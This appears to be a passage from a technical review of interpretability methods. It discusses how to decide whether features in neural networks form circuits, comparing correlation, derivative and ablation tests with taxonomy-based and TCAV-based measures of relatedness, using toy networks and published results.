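where $\mathrm E$ is an average over inputs and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, computed it for all pairs of SAE features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, using 10 million tokens. They added three measures based on whether each feature is on or off. *Necessity* is how often $f$ is on when $g$ is on, *sufficiency* is how often $g$ is on when $f$ is on, and Jaccard similarity is the IoU of the two sets of tokens.

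Because features are sparse, even 10 million tokens can provide too little data. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs were on together for ten tokens or fewer, and a correlation based on so few cases may be due to chance. Correlation can also miss real dependence. Suppose $g$ fires when exactly one of two inputs is present, and each input is present half the time, independently of the other. Knowing only one input doesn't help predict $g$, so both correlations are zero, even though the two inputs together determine $g$. Such cases may not be rare, since Olah and colleagues report finding circuits in image models that compute this "exclusive or".

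The derivative $\partial g/\partial f$, taken at a particular input, gives the effect on $g$ of a very small change in $f$. To estimate the effect of a larger change, researchers multiply it by the distance from a reference value $f_0$:

$$\Delta g\approx\frac{\partial g}{\partial f}\,(f(x)-f_0)$$

One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives of $g$ with respect to all earlier features. The estimate assumes that the network is linear between $f_0$ and $f(x)$, which is often false. Derivatives can also be noisy. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) links SAE features in image transformers with a version of this formula, using each feature's median as the reference. In one model, correcting for noisy derivatives raised the circuits' faithfulness score, which measures how well they reproduce the model's output, from 74 to 94 out of 100. Many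 of the uncorrected links must therefore have been poor indicators of which features mattered to the output.

At the top of the ladder is ablation, which compares $g$ with and without $f$ overwritten:

$$\Delta g=g(x)-g(x\,;\,f\leftarrow 0)$$

A difference shows that $g$ depends on $f$ for that input, directly or indirectly. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence that $g$ doesn't depend on $f$, because another feature may supply the same information. Ablating features in combination could reveal this redundancy. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, ablate one unit at a time instead, because the number of combinations grows exponentially and exceeds a million for just 20 units.

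The outcome also depends on how the SAE divides the activations. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to one word and its variants. In most layers, this lowered the model's score for that word. But with one family of SAEs, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time, apparently because other features carried the same information.

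Ablation can also have the opposite problem, finding dependence almost everywhere. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports such a test on a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Ablating 4,065 features in one layer produced 1,393,850 links to features in three later layers, or about 343 per feature, even though each link had to pass thresholds for size and consistency. Only eight of the ablated features had no links. Grouping features by these links would very likely put nearly all of them in one connected component.

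Randomly chosen features also influence one another. In the study of image transformers, the researchers ablated a circuit's features in one layer and measured how much the activations of its features in later layers fell. The circuits they had found scored about 54 out of 100, while random circuits scored 31 to 36. An ablation effect should therefore count as a link only if it is well above the effect between an arbitrary pair of features.

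### A network small enough to check by hand

The tests can disagree even in a network with two inputs and one output. Let *wheel* and *window* be features with values between 0 and 1, and let

$$\text{car}=2\times\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{wheel}+\text{window}-1.5)$$

This car feature needs both inputs. For comparison, take a second network in which either input is enough:

$$\text{car}=\max(\text{wheel},\text{window})$$

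Setting inputs to zero has these effects:

| Network | Wheel, window | Car | Ablate wheel | Ablate window | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Needs both | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs either | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

When the network needs both inputs and both are at 1, removing either one lowers car by 1, and so does removing both. The single effects add up to 2, twice the effect of removing both inputs, so we can't add the strengths of separate links to get the effect of a group. The derivative also overestimates the effect of removing one input. It is 2 for each input, which predicts that removing wheel will lower car by 2. Car falls by only 1, because it reaches zero when wheel has fallen to 0.5 and then stays there.

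If window is 0, the sum inside the ReLU is negative, so the derivative of car with respect to wheel is zero and ablating wheel changes nothing. A researcher who tested only pictures without windows would conclude that car does not depend on wheel. Raising window from 0 to 1 would reveal the mistake, since car would then go from 0 to 1. This is a good reason to test dependence on inputs where the later feature is active, or to switch features on as well as off.

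In the network that needs either input, ablating just one when both are at 1 has no effect, because the other keeps car at 1. Only ablating both shows that car depends on them. The derivative isn't defined when the inputs are equal. If window is lowered to 0.9, the derivative is 1 for wheel and 0 for window, which suggests that car depends only on wheel, yet ablating wheel lowers car by only 0.1.

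Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that their ablations have this limit. If two "sibling" features can each trigger a later one, neither appears to matter. Olah and colleagues describe an example in InceptionV1, which detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways and then combines them in units that respond to both.

Necessity and sufficiency distinguish the two toy networks, but correlation doesn't. If wheels and windows each appear independently in half the pictures, each has a correlation of 0.58 with car in both networks. When car requires both inputs, wheel has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.5. When either input is enough, wheel has a necessity of 0.67 and a sufficiency of 1.

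Balcells and colleagues use this difference to search for logic-like connections in GPT-2 small. For example, a layer-2 feature for mentions of Estonia is on almost only when two layer-1 features are both on, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. The layer-2 feature seems to need both, but the same figures would arise if it copied only the Estonian one, since any text about Estonia is also about the Baltic region. A researcher would have to ablate each layer-1 feature separately to tell which explanation is right.

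### Common causes and carried signals

Two features can correlate because both respond to a third thing. Suppose that a street in the picture has strength $s$, with variance 1. An early asphalt feature equals $s$ plus some noise, and a later traffic-light feature equals $s$ plus separate noise that reaches it along a different path. If each noise term has variance 0.25, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{1}{1+0.25}=0.8$$

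and yet ablating the asphalt feature doesn't change the traffic-light feature at all. A higher threshold for correlation wouldn't solve the problem, because with less noise $r$ approaches 1.

Measurements on real networks suggest that correlation finds many of the pairs that matter, along with many others. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compares two lists of layer-5 features linked to layer-0 features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. The list based on features being active together has 4,101 entries, and the list based on ablation has 1,113, of which 90.6% are also on the longer list. So about 3,000 of the features found by co-activation had no ablation effect above the threshold. The 90.6% overlap is also weaker evidence for co-activation than it seems. The study that ablated 4,065 features covered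 every sufficiently active layer-5 feature in a model tested on the same type of cell. If the two models' layers are similar in size, a list of 4,101 would include nearly the whole layer, and therefore most ablation targets, by default.

Balcells and colleagues checked their measures against ablation by sampling feature pairs at every level of similarity. The average effect on the later feature rose with similarity for all four measures, though most weakly for Jaccard. They call the measures at least weak indicators of causal effect, and argue that when two features are highly correlated, the earlier one probably causes the later one to fire. This seems reasonable for an average pair, but it doesn't justify treating any single correlation as a link.

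The residual stream creates a subtler difficulty because what a feature adds to it persists. If researchers train a separate SAE on each layer, several SAEs may learn the same direction, and an apparent chain of features is then one unchanged signal. Balcells and colleagues found such a chain for the word "panic" across six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between features in adjacent layers.

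When a network carries a signal from one feature to another without computing anything in between, the later feature does depend on the earlier one. Unlike two features that share a common cause, such a pair passes every test for dependence. One feature precedes the other, the weight between them is large, they correlate almost perfectly, the derivative is positive, and ablating the earlier feature switches the later one off.

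Because the stream is a sum, we can separate what a layer carries from what it computes. Suppose we remove $f$ from the stream just before layer $l$. The input to $g$, before its nonlinear function, changes by

$$-f(x)\,\mathbf e_g\cdot\mathbf d_f\;+\;\mathbf e_g\cdot(\Delta\mathbf u_l+\Delta\mathbf v_l)$$

where $\Delta\mathbf u_l$ and $\Delta\mathbf v_l$ are the resulting changes in what the attention block and the MLP add. The term with $\mathbf d_f$ is the signal that passes straight through. The rest comes from the layer's own processing, and a link that claims to show computation should get much of its strength from there.

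In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction without running the model. For each SAE feature in Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, they look for similar directions in the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. A feature that resembles only something already in the stream was probably carried over. One that resembles only an attention or MLP feature is probably new, and one that resembles both was probably there before and then processed. To test these guesses, they removed the most similar earlier feature, which switched the later feature off more often than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar. When a feature had several active predecessors, removing one of them weakened it less, as in the toy network where either input is enough.

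The share of features that persists from one layer to the next depends on what counts as the same feature. Two studies of GPT-2 small used the same SAEs but got quite different figures. Balcells and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.95, a threshold they chose by checking whether pairs seemed to have equivalent meanings. With that threshold, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and around 80% did so in the later layers. Cho and colleagues required a cosine similarity of only 0.3 between the features' directions, about three times the average for random pairs. By that standard, 86.8% of features in the first layer had no close match in the second, but 60–70% of features persisted in later transitions.

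Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on all layers of a model so that a persistent signal would keep the same feature across layers. They expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. For any one token, though, features were often active at only one layer, and that layer could differ between tokens. Persistence is therefore common but far from universal, and features stayed on across more layers in larger models.

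Persistent pairs also look related. Cho and colleagues report that in GPT-2 small, the written descriptions of the most persistent pairs had an average similarity of 0.68, against 0.16 for comparison pairs. In Gemma 2 2B the figures were 0.61 and 0.32. A linking rule that requires both strong dependence and close meaning will therefore tend to pick copies first. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also reports concepts that persist along the paths of its circuits, especially in later layers. Before treating a chain of related features as a circuit, we should check that it contains more than copies of one feature.

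### Four kinds of relatedness

If concepts come from a taxonomy, their distance can be a matter of arithmetic. Massidda and Bacciu use a measure that Jiang and Conrath proposed in 1997. It starts from how much information a concept carries:

$$\mathrm{IC}(c)=-\ln P(c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the chance that a noun drawn at random from a large body of text refers to $c$ or to some kind of $c$. Broad concepts have high probabilities and so carry little information. The distance between two concepts $a$ and $b$ is then

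$$d(a,b)=\mathrm{IC}(a)+\mathrm{IC}(b)-2\,\mathrm{IC}(m)$$

where $m$ is their nearest shared ancestor. The distance is small when $m$ is nearly as specific as $a$ and $b$ themselves.

Take some made-up probabilities: 0.01 each for "dog" and "cat", 0.04 for "carnivore", 0.02 for "chair" and 0.8 for "whole", WordNet's term for anything that counts as a single object. Dogs and cats meet at "carnivore", and dogs and chairs only at "whole", so

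$$d(\text{dog},\text{cat})=4.6+4.6-2(3.2)\approx 2.8$$

$$d(\text{dog},\text{chair})=4.6+3.9-2(0.2)\approx 8.1$$

Software usually converts the distance to a similarity by taking $1/d$, which gives 0.36 for dog and cat and 0.12 for dog and chair. A threshold between these values would link the animals and leave out the chair.

This measure uses nothing from the network except the labels, so it can't simply repeat the test of dependence. Its weakness is that the taxonomy records only which things are kinds of other things, and a wheel is part of a car, not a kind of car. In WordNet, the closest heading that covers both is "instrumentality", which includes most tools, devices and vehicles. If wheels and cars each have a probability of 0.01 and instrumentality has 0.4, their distance is 7.4, almost as far as a dog from a chair. A car and a truck share the closer heading "motor vehicle". If trucks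 also have a probability of 0.01 and motor vehicle has 0.03, a car and a truck are only 2.2 apart. The measure would therefore link a car unit to a truck unit but reject the wheel unit that helps detect the car.

Another approach compares the inputs that activate two features most strongly. If $S_f$ and $S_g$ are those sets of inputs, Kwon and colleagues compute

$$\frac{|S_f\cap S_g|}{|S_f|}$$

The overlap score needs no labels, and it can connect a wheel unit to a car unit if enough of the wheel unit's top images show cars. Overlap is rare by chance. If each set holds 50 images out of 50,000, two unrelated features share 0.05 images on average. But things that appear together get a high overlap even if their meanings differ, so a sheep unit and a grass unit could look closely related. The score is also a coarse form of correlation, so a method that tests dependence by correlation and relatedness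 by overlap measures much the same thing twice and does not guard against common causes.

Researchers can also represent each feature as a vector and measure the angle between vectors. The vector can be the list of the feature's activations over many inputs, but the cosine between two such lists is nearly a correlation, as Balcells and colleagues note, so the same objection applies. The vector can also be the direction that the feature adds to the residual stream. Balcells and colleagues got unpromising early results with this method in GPT-2 small, while Laptev and colleagues found it useful in Gemma 2 2B. It assumes that a direction keeps its meaning from one layer to the next. This assumption makes no sense in a plain convolutional network, because each layer has its own units and the directions share no coordinates. Researchers must instead take the images that activate each feature most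 and compare the vectors that a single shared layer or a separate model assigns to them.

A language model can judge whether two features are related from their written descriptions. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched SAE features across the layers of Gemma 2 by the similarity of their weights. They then had a language model compare the descriptions in each matched pair and label them "same", "maybe" or "different". Pairs with more similar weights were more likely to be labelled "same". Almost no pairs in the earliest layers got that label, but it is unclear whether the matching or the descriptions were at fault. Early features may respond to several things, which makes them hard to describe.

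A judge of this kind can recognise that a wheel belongs to a car or that rain makes streets wet, which a taxonomy of kinds can't. However, it judges only the features' descriptions, not the features themselves. Balcells and colleagues found a layer-0 feature described as "words related to padding or cushioning" that had a correlation of 0.99 with a layer-1 feature described as being for objects with flat surfaces. The descriptions seem unrelated, but the layer-0 feature responds to the words "pad" and "pads". Another feature, described as being for names followed by a country, responds to the letters "aur", as does its partner in the next layer. Here strong dependence revealed a bad label, whereas a rule that required related descriptions would have discarded the link.

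### Should a link require both conditions?

Dependence and relatedness can each hold without the other. The top row of this table comes from Olah and colleagues' work on InceptionV1, and the bottom row is hypothetical.

| | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent | An early curve detector excites a later detector of curves with the same orientation | A car unit excites units in the next layer that mainly detect dogs |
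| Not dependent | Units for car wheels and bicycle wheels, in different layers, that don't affect each other | Units for piano keys and clouds, in different layers, that don't affect each other |

Dependence between related features can be negative. Early curve detectors inhibit later ones of the opposite orientation, and the pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Kwon and colleagues set negative effects to zero, so their method would miss connections like these even though the concepts are closely related.

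The debate is about the upper right cell, where features depend on each other but seem unrelated. Kwon and colleagues want to exclude these pairs. They argue that a network's nonlinear functions can produce a strong measured influence between units with nothing in common, and that such links are uninterpretable and may misrepresent how the units relate.

Requiring relatedness has some merit. With hundreds of links per feature, people need a way to choose which to examine, and a path from blue tones to blue scales to blue feathers is much easier to follow than one that jumps between topics. Polysemantic units also produce confusing links. If we label the cat-and-car unit "cat", its influence on a truck unit will look bizarre, and a relatedness filter would remove that link.

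Massidda and Bacciu offer some evidence that relatedness can indicate dependence. They used derivatives to estimate the influence between the directions in a group and found it consistently positive for related concepts. When they assigned concepts at random, the average influence was zero. But strong positive and negative influences could also average to zero, so the control doesn't show that unrelated directions have no influence on one another.

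The argument is weaker as a claim about what the network does. If ablating $f$ changes $g$, then $g$ depends on $f$ for that input, however we label them. If we call the link spurious because it is hard to interpret, we mistake a limit of our understanding for a fact about the network. In the example of the mislabelled cat unit, the link to trucks is correct and the label needs fixing.

Computation also often combines unlike features. Besides the car unit with its wheels and windows, Olah and colleagues show a dog-head detector that draws on eyes, snout, fur and tongue. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* describes features in GPT-2 small that merge the concepts of several earlier features or drop some of them, and links between features whose concepts are related as cause and effect. In these cases, the network turns some kinds of information into another.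 A strict similarity test would tend to delete these links and keep those that copy a feature, which is the opposite of what is needed to find computation.

Much of this conflict comes from treating relatedness as a single property. Wheels and cars are different kinds of thing but closely associated, so they count as unrelated in a taxonomy but may well count as related under a measure based on shared images or a language model. Measures of association are therefore better suited to circuits in which parts make up wholes. They still won't help with connections that don't match any human category, such as the car signal that feeds into dog detectors.

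Relatedness is probably better used to sort links after a separate test has established dependence. A researcher would ablate earlier features on inputs where the later one is active, keep the strongest links regardless of meaning, and then mark which links join related concepts. The researcher could also report how much of the later feature's input comes from features that a relatedness filter would remove. For the toy car feature, a filter based on taxonomy would remove both wheel and window, which are the car feature's only inputs.

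## Circuits built from a hierarchy of concepts

Massidda and Bacciu (2022) build circuits by combining the order of a network's layers with the WordNet hierarchy. Massidda had already grouped units this way in a 2021 master's thesis, *Ontology-Driven Evaluation of Semantic Alignment Between Artificial Neurons and Visual Concepts*. The 2022 paper also covers learned directions and measures how much they influence one another.

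### From labels to groups

The method starts with a list of pairs $(d,c)$, each made up of a direction $d$ and a concept $c$ whose alignment score exceeds a threshold. These pairs, not the directions themselves, are the nodes of the graph. A unit that aligns with five concepts therefore supplies five nodes. A link runs from $(d,c)$ to $(d',c')$ when

$$l_d<l_{d'}\quad\text{and}\quad s(c,c')>t$$

where $l_d$ is the layer of $d$, $s$ is the Jiang–Conrath similarity and $t$ is a second threshold. Every connected component with more than one node counts as a circuit.

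Two nodes in the same layer never have a direct link, but a third node in another layer can connect them. Two nodes with the same concept in different layers always have a direct link, because the distance between a concept and itself is zero, so the similarity is infinite.

Take six aligned pairs in a network with three layers. Unit A responds to both dogs and chairs, so it supplies two of them.

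| Layer | Aligned pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | A–dog, A–chair |
| 2 | B–cat, C–sofa |
| 3 | D–dog, E–table |

We can reuse the made-up probabilities from the earlier example of dogs, cats and chairs, and add 0.01 for "sofa", 0.02 for "table", 0.04 for "seat" and 0.1 for "furniture". Chairs and tables meet at "furniture", so their distance is $3.9+3.9-2(2.3)=3.2$ and their similarity is $1/3.2=0.31$. In the same way, chair and sofa score 0.48, dog and cat 0.36, and sofa and table 0.26. An animal and a piece of furniture score only 0.11 or 0.12. Lowering the threshold has this effect:

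| Threshold | Circuits | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | {A–dog, D–dog} | the other four |
| 0.4 | {A–dog, D–dog}, {A–chair, C–sofa} | B–cat, E–table |
| 0.3 | {A–dog, B–cat, D–dog}, {A–chair, C–sofa, E–table} | none |
| 0.1 | all six nodes together | none |

The number of circuits rises from one to two and then falls back to one, so it is a poor measure of how well the method works. Massidda and Bacciu nevertheless see it as an advantage of recall that it yields more circuits than IoU in ResNet-18, at thresholds that give similar numbers of aligned concepts. Recall probably yields more because it tends to give a unit several narrow labels, such as "bandstand" and "pavilion", which leaves more close neighbours in WordNet to link.

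At a threshold of 0.3, the sofa and table nodes belong to the same circuit, although their similarity is only 0.26, because both link to the chair node. In a long chain of such links, the concepts at the two ends may have little in common. Unit A belongs to both this circuit and the dog circuit, so ablating the dog circuit by switching off its units also removes A's response to chairs.

Massidda and Bacciu leave the choice of threshold to the user. In their two main examples, they set it at 0.2 for a clothing circuit and 0.7 for an animal circuit. If similarity is one over distance, these values allow distances of up to 5 and about 1.4. The dog and cat nodes above would be linked at 0.2 but not at 0.7.

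### The clothing circuit

Massidda and Bacciu tested the method on three convolutional networks, AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet, pretrained to sort photographs into the 365 scene classes of Places-365. They examined only the later layers, which in AlexNet were the last two convolutional layers and the three fully connected layers after them. The concepts were Broden's object labels and the broader WordNet categories above them. The broader concepts help keep groups connected. For example, "garment" is close to both "shirt" and "trouser", so it can link units that respond to one with units that respond to the other.

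Their main example is a circuit of 27 AlexNet units that align with six concepts: clothing, garment, trouser, sweater, shirt and jersey. They required a recall above 0.3. The hidden layers they searched have about 8,700 units in the standard version of AlexNet, so the circuit contains about 0.3% of them.

To find out what these units contribute, Massidda and Bacciu ablated all 27 and measured the change in top-5 accuracy for each scene class. This is the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses. As a control, they ablated only the units aligned with "jersey", the circuit's most common concept. They list the five classes that suffered most in each case. Where a class is missing from a list, its drop can't be larger than the smallest one listed:

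| Scene class | Drop without the whole circuit | Drop without the "jersey" units |
|---|---|---|
| clothing store | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| gift shop | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| dressing room | 0.05 | at most 0.02 |
| fabric store | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| closet | 0.03 | at most 0.02 |
| hardware store | at most 0.03 | 0.03 |
| castle | at most 0.03 | 0.02 |

Four of the five classes in the first list involve clothes or cloth. With 365 classes, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the 27 units are clearly involved in recognising places that contain clothing. The network gets worse at recognising dressing rooms and closets only when the whole circuit is removed, which suggests that the units without a "jersey" label also contribute.

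However, the control is too weak to show that the units belong together. The "jersey" units are only part of the circuit, and removing more units usually does more damage, whichever units they are. A fair comparison would remove 27 other units from the same layers. The numbers may also come from few images. If Massidda and Bacciu used the standard validation set of Places-365, which has 100 images per class, the largest drop corresponds to eight images. Fabric stores did better when more units were removed, but only by one image.

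The linking rule puts nearly every unit with a clothing label in the circuit, provided such units occur in at least two layers. The ablation therefore tests whether units that respond to clothes help the network recognise places full of clothes. The result would look the same if each unit contributed separately, with no influence on the others. Ablating a random group of equal size for comparison wouldn't rule this out.

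Some units may also respond to scenes rather than to the concepts in their labels. A unit in a fully connected layer has one activation for the whole image, so the mask that Massidda and Bacciu compare with a concept covers all of the image or none of it. If such a unit activates for shop interiors where jerseys hang on racks, it can align with "jersey" without detecting jerseys. That would explain why removing it hurts performance on the class "clothing store". How many of the labels this could affect depends on how many of the 27 units are in fully connected layers.

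### A shared kind or a shared look?

The taxonomy can also give a group the wrong name. Suppose the method found a circuit for passages and conduits, and ablating it lowered top-5 accuracy mainly for aqueducts and viaducts. The network couldn't just have started to confuse the two, since an aqueduct mistaken for a viaduct would still count as correct if "aqueduct" ranked second.

WordNet would explain only one of these drops. It classes an aqueduct as a kind of conduit, which is a kind of passage, but a viaduct as a kind of bridge. The closest heading they share is "artifact", which covers almost everything people make. In photographs, though, the two often look almost the same, with a row of tall arches crossing a valley. The units might therefore respond to arches, and have received their labels only because many conduits in the annotated pictures have them.

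Places-365 also has classes for arches and corridors, which can help distinguish these explanations. A corridor is a passage that usually has no arches, while an arch is neither a passage nor a conduit. If the circuit detected passages, ablating it should hurt the classification of corridors more than that of arches. The opposite result would suggest that the circuit detects a shared appearance.

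If the units turned out to have arches in common, the group could still be a real circuit. Units that detect curved edges, columns and repeated openings might work together to recognise arches, and the method would have grouped them under the wrong concept. But finding such a circuit would then depend on luck, since the method would miss any arch unit whose best label was "church" or "bridge".

### Measuring influence along a link

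The ablation test treats a circuit as a set of units and ignores its links. For those, Massidda and Bacciu adapt TCAV, which estimates how a concept's direction affects a class score, so that it measures the effect of one hidden direction on another. Let $\mathbf a$ be the activations of the earlier layer on image $x$, and $h_p(\mathbf a)$ the value of the later direction at position $p$. The effect of a small push along the earlier direction is

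$$S_p(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{h_p(\mathbf a+\varepsilon\bar{\mathbf v})-h_p(\mathbf a)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf v}$ applies the earlier direction's weights at every position of the layer at once. The weight of the link is the share of positions showing the later concept at which this effect is positive, minus one half:

$$w=\frac{\#\{(x,p):\ p\text{ shows }c'\text{ and }S_p(x)>0\}}{\#\{(x,p):\ p\text{ shows }c'\}}-0.5$$

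The weight ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. If 1,000 positions show an animal and the push raises the "animal" direction at 614 of them, the weight is 0.114.

Massidda and Bacciu applied this measure to directions that they had learned from concept masks, since these matched their concepts better than single units did. One circuit in ResNet-18 has 16 such directions for six animal concepts, each with an F1 score above 0.5. They give these weights for some of the links between two consecutive convolutional layers:

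| Earlier direction | To "animal" | To "placental mammal" |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.114 | 0.210 |
| vertebrate | 0.358 | 0.368 |
| placental mammal | 0.061 | 0.259 |

All six are positive. The push helps at 56% of positions for the weakest link and 87% for the strongest. Both layers are in the same residual block, and its shortcut connection bypasses them together, so it can't carry the signal from the first layer to the second. The influence has to pass through the weights that connect them.

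The earlier "vertebrate" direction influences the later "animal" direction with about three times the weight of the earlier "animal" direction. Closeness in WordNet therefore doesn't predict how strong a link will be, even within a circuit that the taxonomy defines.

Randomising the concepts brought the average weight down to zero. This is a better control than the one for ablation because it changes the relation between the concepts while keeping the measure the same. It rules out the possibility that earlier directions tend to excite later ones whether or not their concepts are related. The result is good evidence that directions for related concepts tend to influence each other positively.

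A single link is harder to interpret, because the random weights' average of zero doesn't show how widely they vary. If random pairs often reach 0.2 or −0.2, then 0.061 is unremarkable, while 0.368 may still stand out. The six links in the table also share only five directions, so they aren't six independent confirmations.

### Influence or overlap

The concepts in the animal circuit are nested. Every position that shows a placental mammal also shows a vertebrate and an animal, and in everyday photographs nearly all animals large enough to annotate are vertebrates. The masks for "animal" and "vertebrate" are therefore probably almost identical, and a classifier trained on either would learn nearly the same direction. Kim and colleagues noted in their original TCAV work that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often give directions that are far from perpendicular.

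Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show how this can mislead in *Explaining Explainability*. They trained a network on artificial images of coloured shapes, in which only triangles could be red. The TCAV score for "red" was high for the class "striped triangles", even though that class doesn't depend on colour. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on red. In a second dataset, where any shape could be red, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the first dataset, the direction for "red" evidently also partly represented "triangle".

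The same thing could happen between hidden layers. The seemingly separate contributions of "animal", "vertebrate" and "placental mammal" could all come from one signal that the three concepts share. Randomising the concepts doesn't test for this, because two concepts picked at random rarely have overlapping masks. A researcher could instead remove from the "vertebrate" direction whatever it shares with the "animal" direction in the same layer, then check whether the remainder still has any influence.

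Two directions for the same concept may have different effects. Nicolson and colleagues trained directions for the concept "cross" in two neighbouring layers and found that one appeared to support a class while the other appeared to oppose it. Across 16 concepts and six classes in a ResNet-50, layers disagreed completely in only 2.1% of cases, but they disagreed a fair amount in 14%. A link from "animal" in one layer to "animal" in another therefore does not necessarily copy the concept unchanged, and its weight may depend on which two layers the researcher picks.

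### Later tests of the link weight

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, arrived at nearly the same measure, apparently independently. They write that no existing approach could quantify how a concept in one layer affects a concept in another, although Massidda and Bacciu had published their measure two years earlier. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis add a significance test: they compute each link repeatedly with different sets of random images and discard links whose scores are statistically insignificant.

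This precaution matters because scores of this type can vary a lot between runs. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn that a user may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5, the neutral value, in the next. These scores would give link weights of 0.2 and 0. Their analysis concerns the random images that a concept's examples are compared with, whereas Massidda and Bacciu learn from masks on a sample of Broden. A different sample would still give somewhat different directions, so the directions should be fitted several times before anyone relies on the weaker links in the animal circuit.

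Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the directions become steadily more stable as the number of random images grows, but the scores may not. Because the score counts only signs, when the true effect is close to zero, even a tiny change in the direction can turn a "yes" into a "no".

Counting signs also treats no effect as a negative one. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that zero and negative sensitivities both give a TCAV score of zero. On Massidda and Bacciu's scale, a direction with no influence anywhere would have a weight of −0.5, the same as one that always suppresses the later direction. Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, which for a link would give

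$$w_\alpha=\text{average of }\Phi\big(\alpha\,S_p(x)\big)-0.5$$

over the positions that show the later concept. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. An effect of zero then adds nothing, a weak effect adds little, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the count approaches a firm yes or no.

### Beyond kinds of things

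Massidda and Bacciu acknowledge two shortcuts. They rescale either the concept mask or the activation map to make their sizes match, which ignores how filter spacing and padding shift the region that a unit responds to. This could make the labels and link weights less accurate near the edges of objects. They also compute link weights only within circuits, because the calculation takes a lot of computation. Apart from the randomised control, they therefore don't measure links between concepts that WordNet places far apart, and would miss any strong ones.

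Their definitions allow other relations between concepts, such as "part of", but their experiments use only a similarity based on kinds. A commonsense knowledge graph records many types of relation and could supply the others. Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo tried one with over two million concepts and 58 types of relation in *Towards Understanding Deep Representations in CNN* (2024). They labelled the units of a ResNet-152 with Network Dissection, selected the ten most useful units for each class, and looked up every pair of those units' concepts in the graph. To check a relation such as "a wheel is part of a bicycle", they ran pictures of the relation through the network and looked for both concepts among the ten most active units.

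Few relations passed the check. For a dataset of 40 human actions, the graph yielded 339 class-level relations, and 8% of them passed more than once. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, 2% of 137 did. This may be partly because the graph and the annotated pictures often use different names for the same relation. Only seven of the 339 relations appeared in both sources when names had to match exactly, compared with 51 under looser matching.

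Even the relations that passed aren't evidence of a circuit. A picture of a bicycle contains wheels, so it will activate a bicycle unit and a wheel unit whether or not the network connects them. All the units also came from the last convolutional layer, so none of them could take input from another. The knowledge graph gives a richer notion of relatedness, but the study doesn't test whether one unit depends on another.

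Other researchers have asked whether networks follow a hierarchy of concepts at all. Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, derive a taxonomy from the network instead of imposing one on it. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies SAEs to every layer of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and finds that features in the later layers reflect the ImageNet hierarchy. WordNet is therefore a less arbitrary choice for late layers, where Massidda and Bacciu worked, than for early ones. However, features in a layer can reflect a hierarchy even if none of them is used to compute another.

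Bykov and colleagues start from the weights, so they need no similarity threshold. They take the three units with the most significant weights into the class score for "safe" in a ResNet-18, and the top four for "monitor", and only then look at the units' labels. A unit with an unexpected label therefore stays in the circuit, whereas selecting units by a taxonomy would have removed it. The approach works directly only for the last step before the output.

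## Circuits in image models without a fixed list of concepts

Massidda and Bacciu's method can find circuits only for concepts that annotators have marked and that WordNet contains. Later methods avoid this limit by using the images that most strongly activate a feature to represent its concept. They also measure influence between features while building a circuit rather than afterwards, so each link has some evidence that one feature depends on the other.

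### Two predecessors

Kowal and colleagues build their Visual Concept Connectome from pictures of a single class. In each layer, they divide the pictures into regions with similar activations, run every region through the network on its own, and cluster the results. Each cluster, such as one of wheels or one of patches of road, counts as a concept. They compute the links between clusters with the measure adapted from TCAV. For the class "tow truck" in VGG16, an older image classifier, wheels and asphalt in one layer both contribute to "wheel on the road" in the next, a combination that a taxonomy of kinds would miss. A cluster is a region in the space of activations rather than a set of units, and Kwon and colleagues object that this makes it hard to locate a concept in the network.

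Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, work with single units instead. A user supplies a few dozen images of a concept, and the method scores each pair of units in successive layers by

$$A(m,n)=\text{average over images of }\ |a_m|\cdot\frac{\partial \lVert a_n\rVert}{\partial a_m}$$

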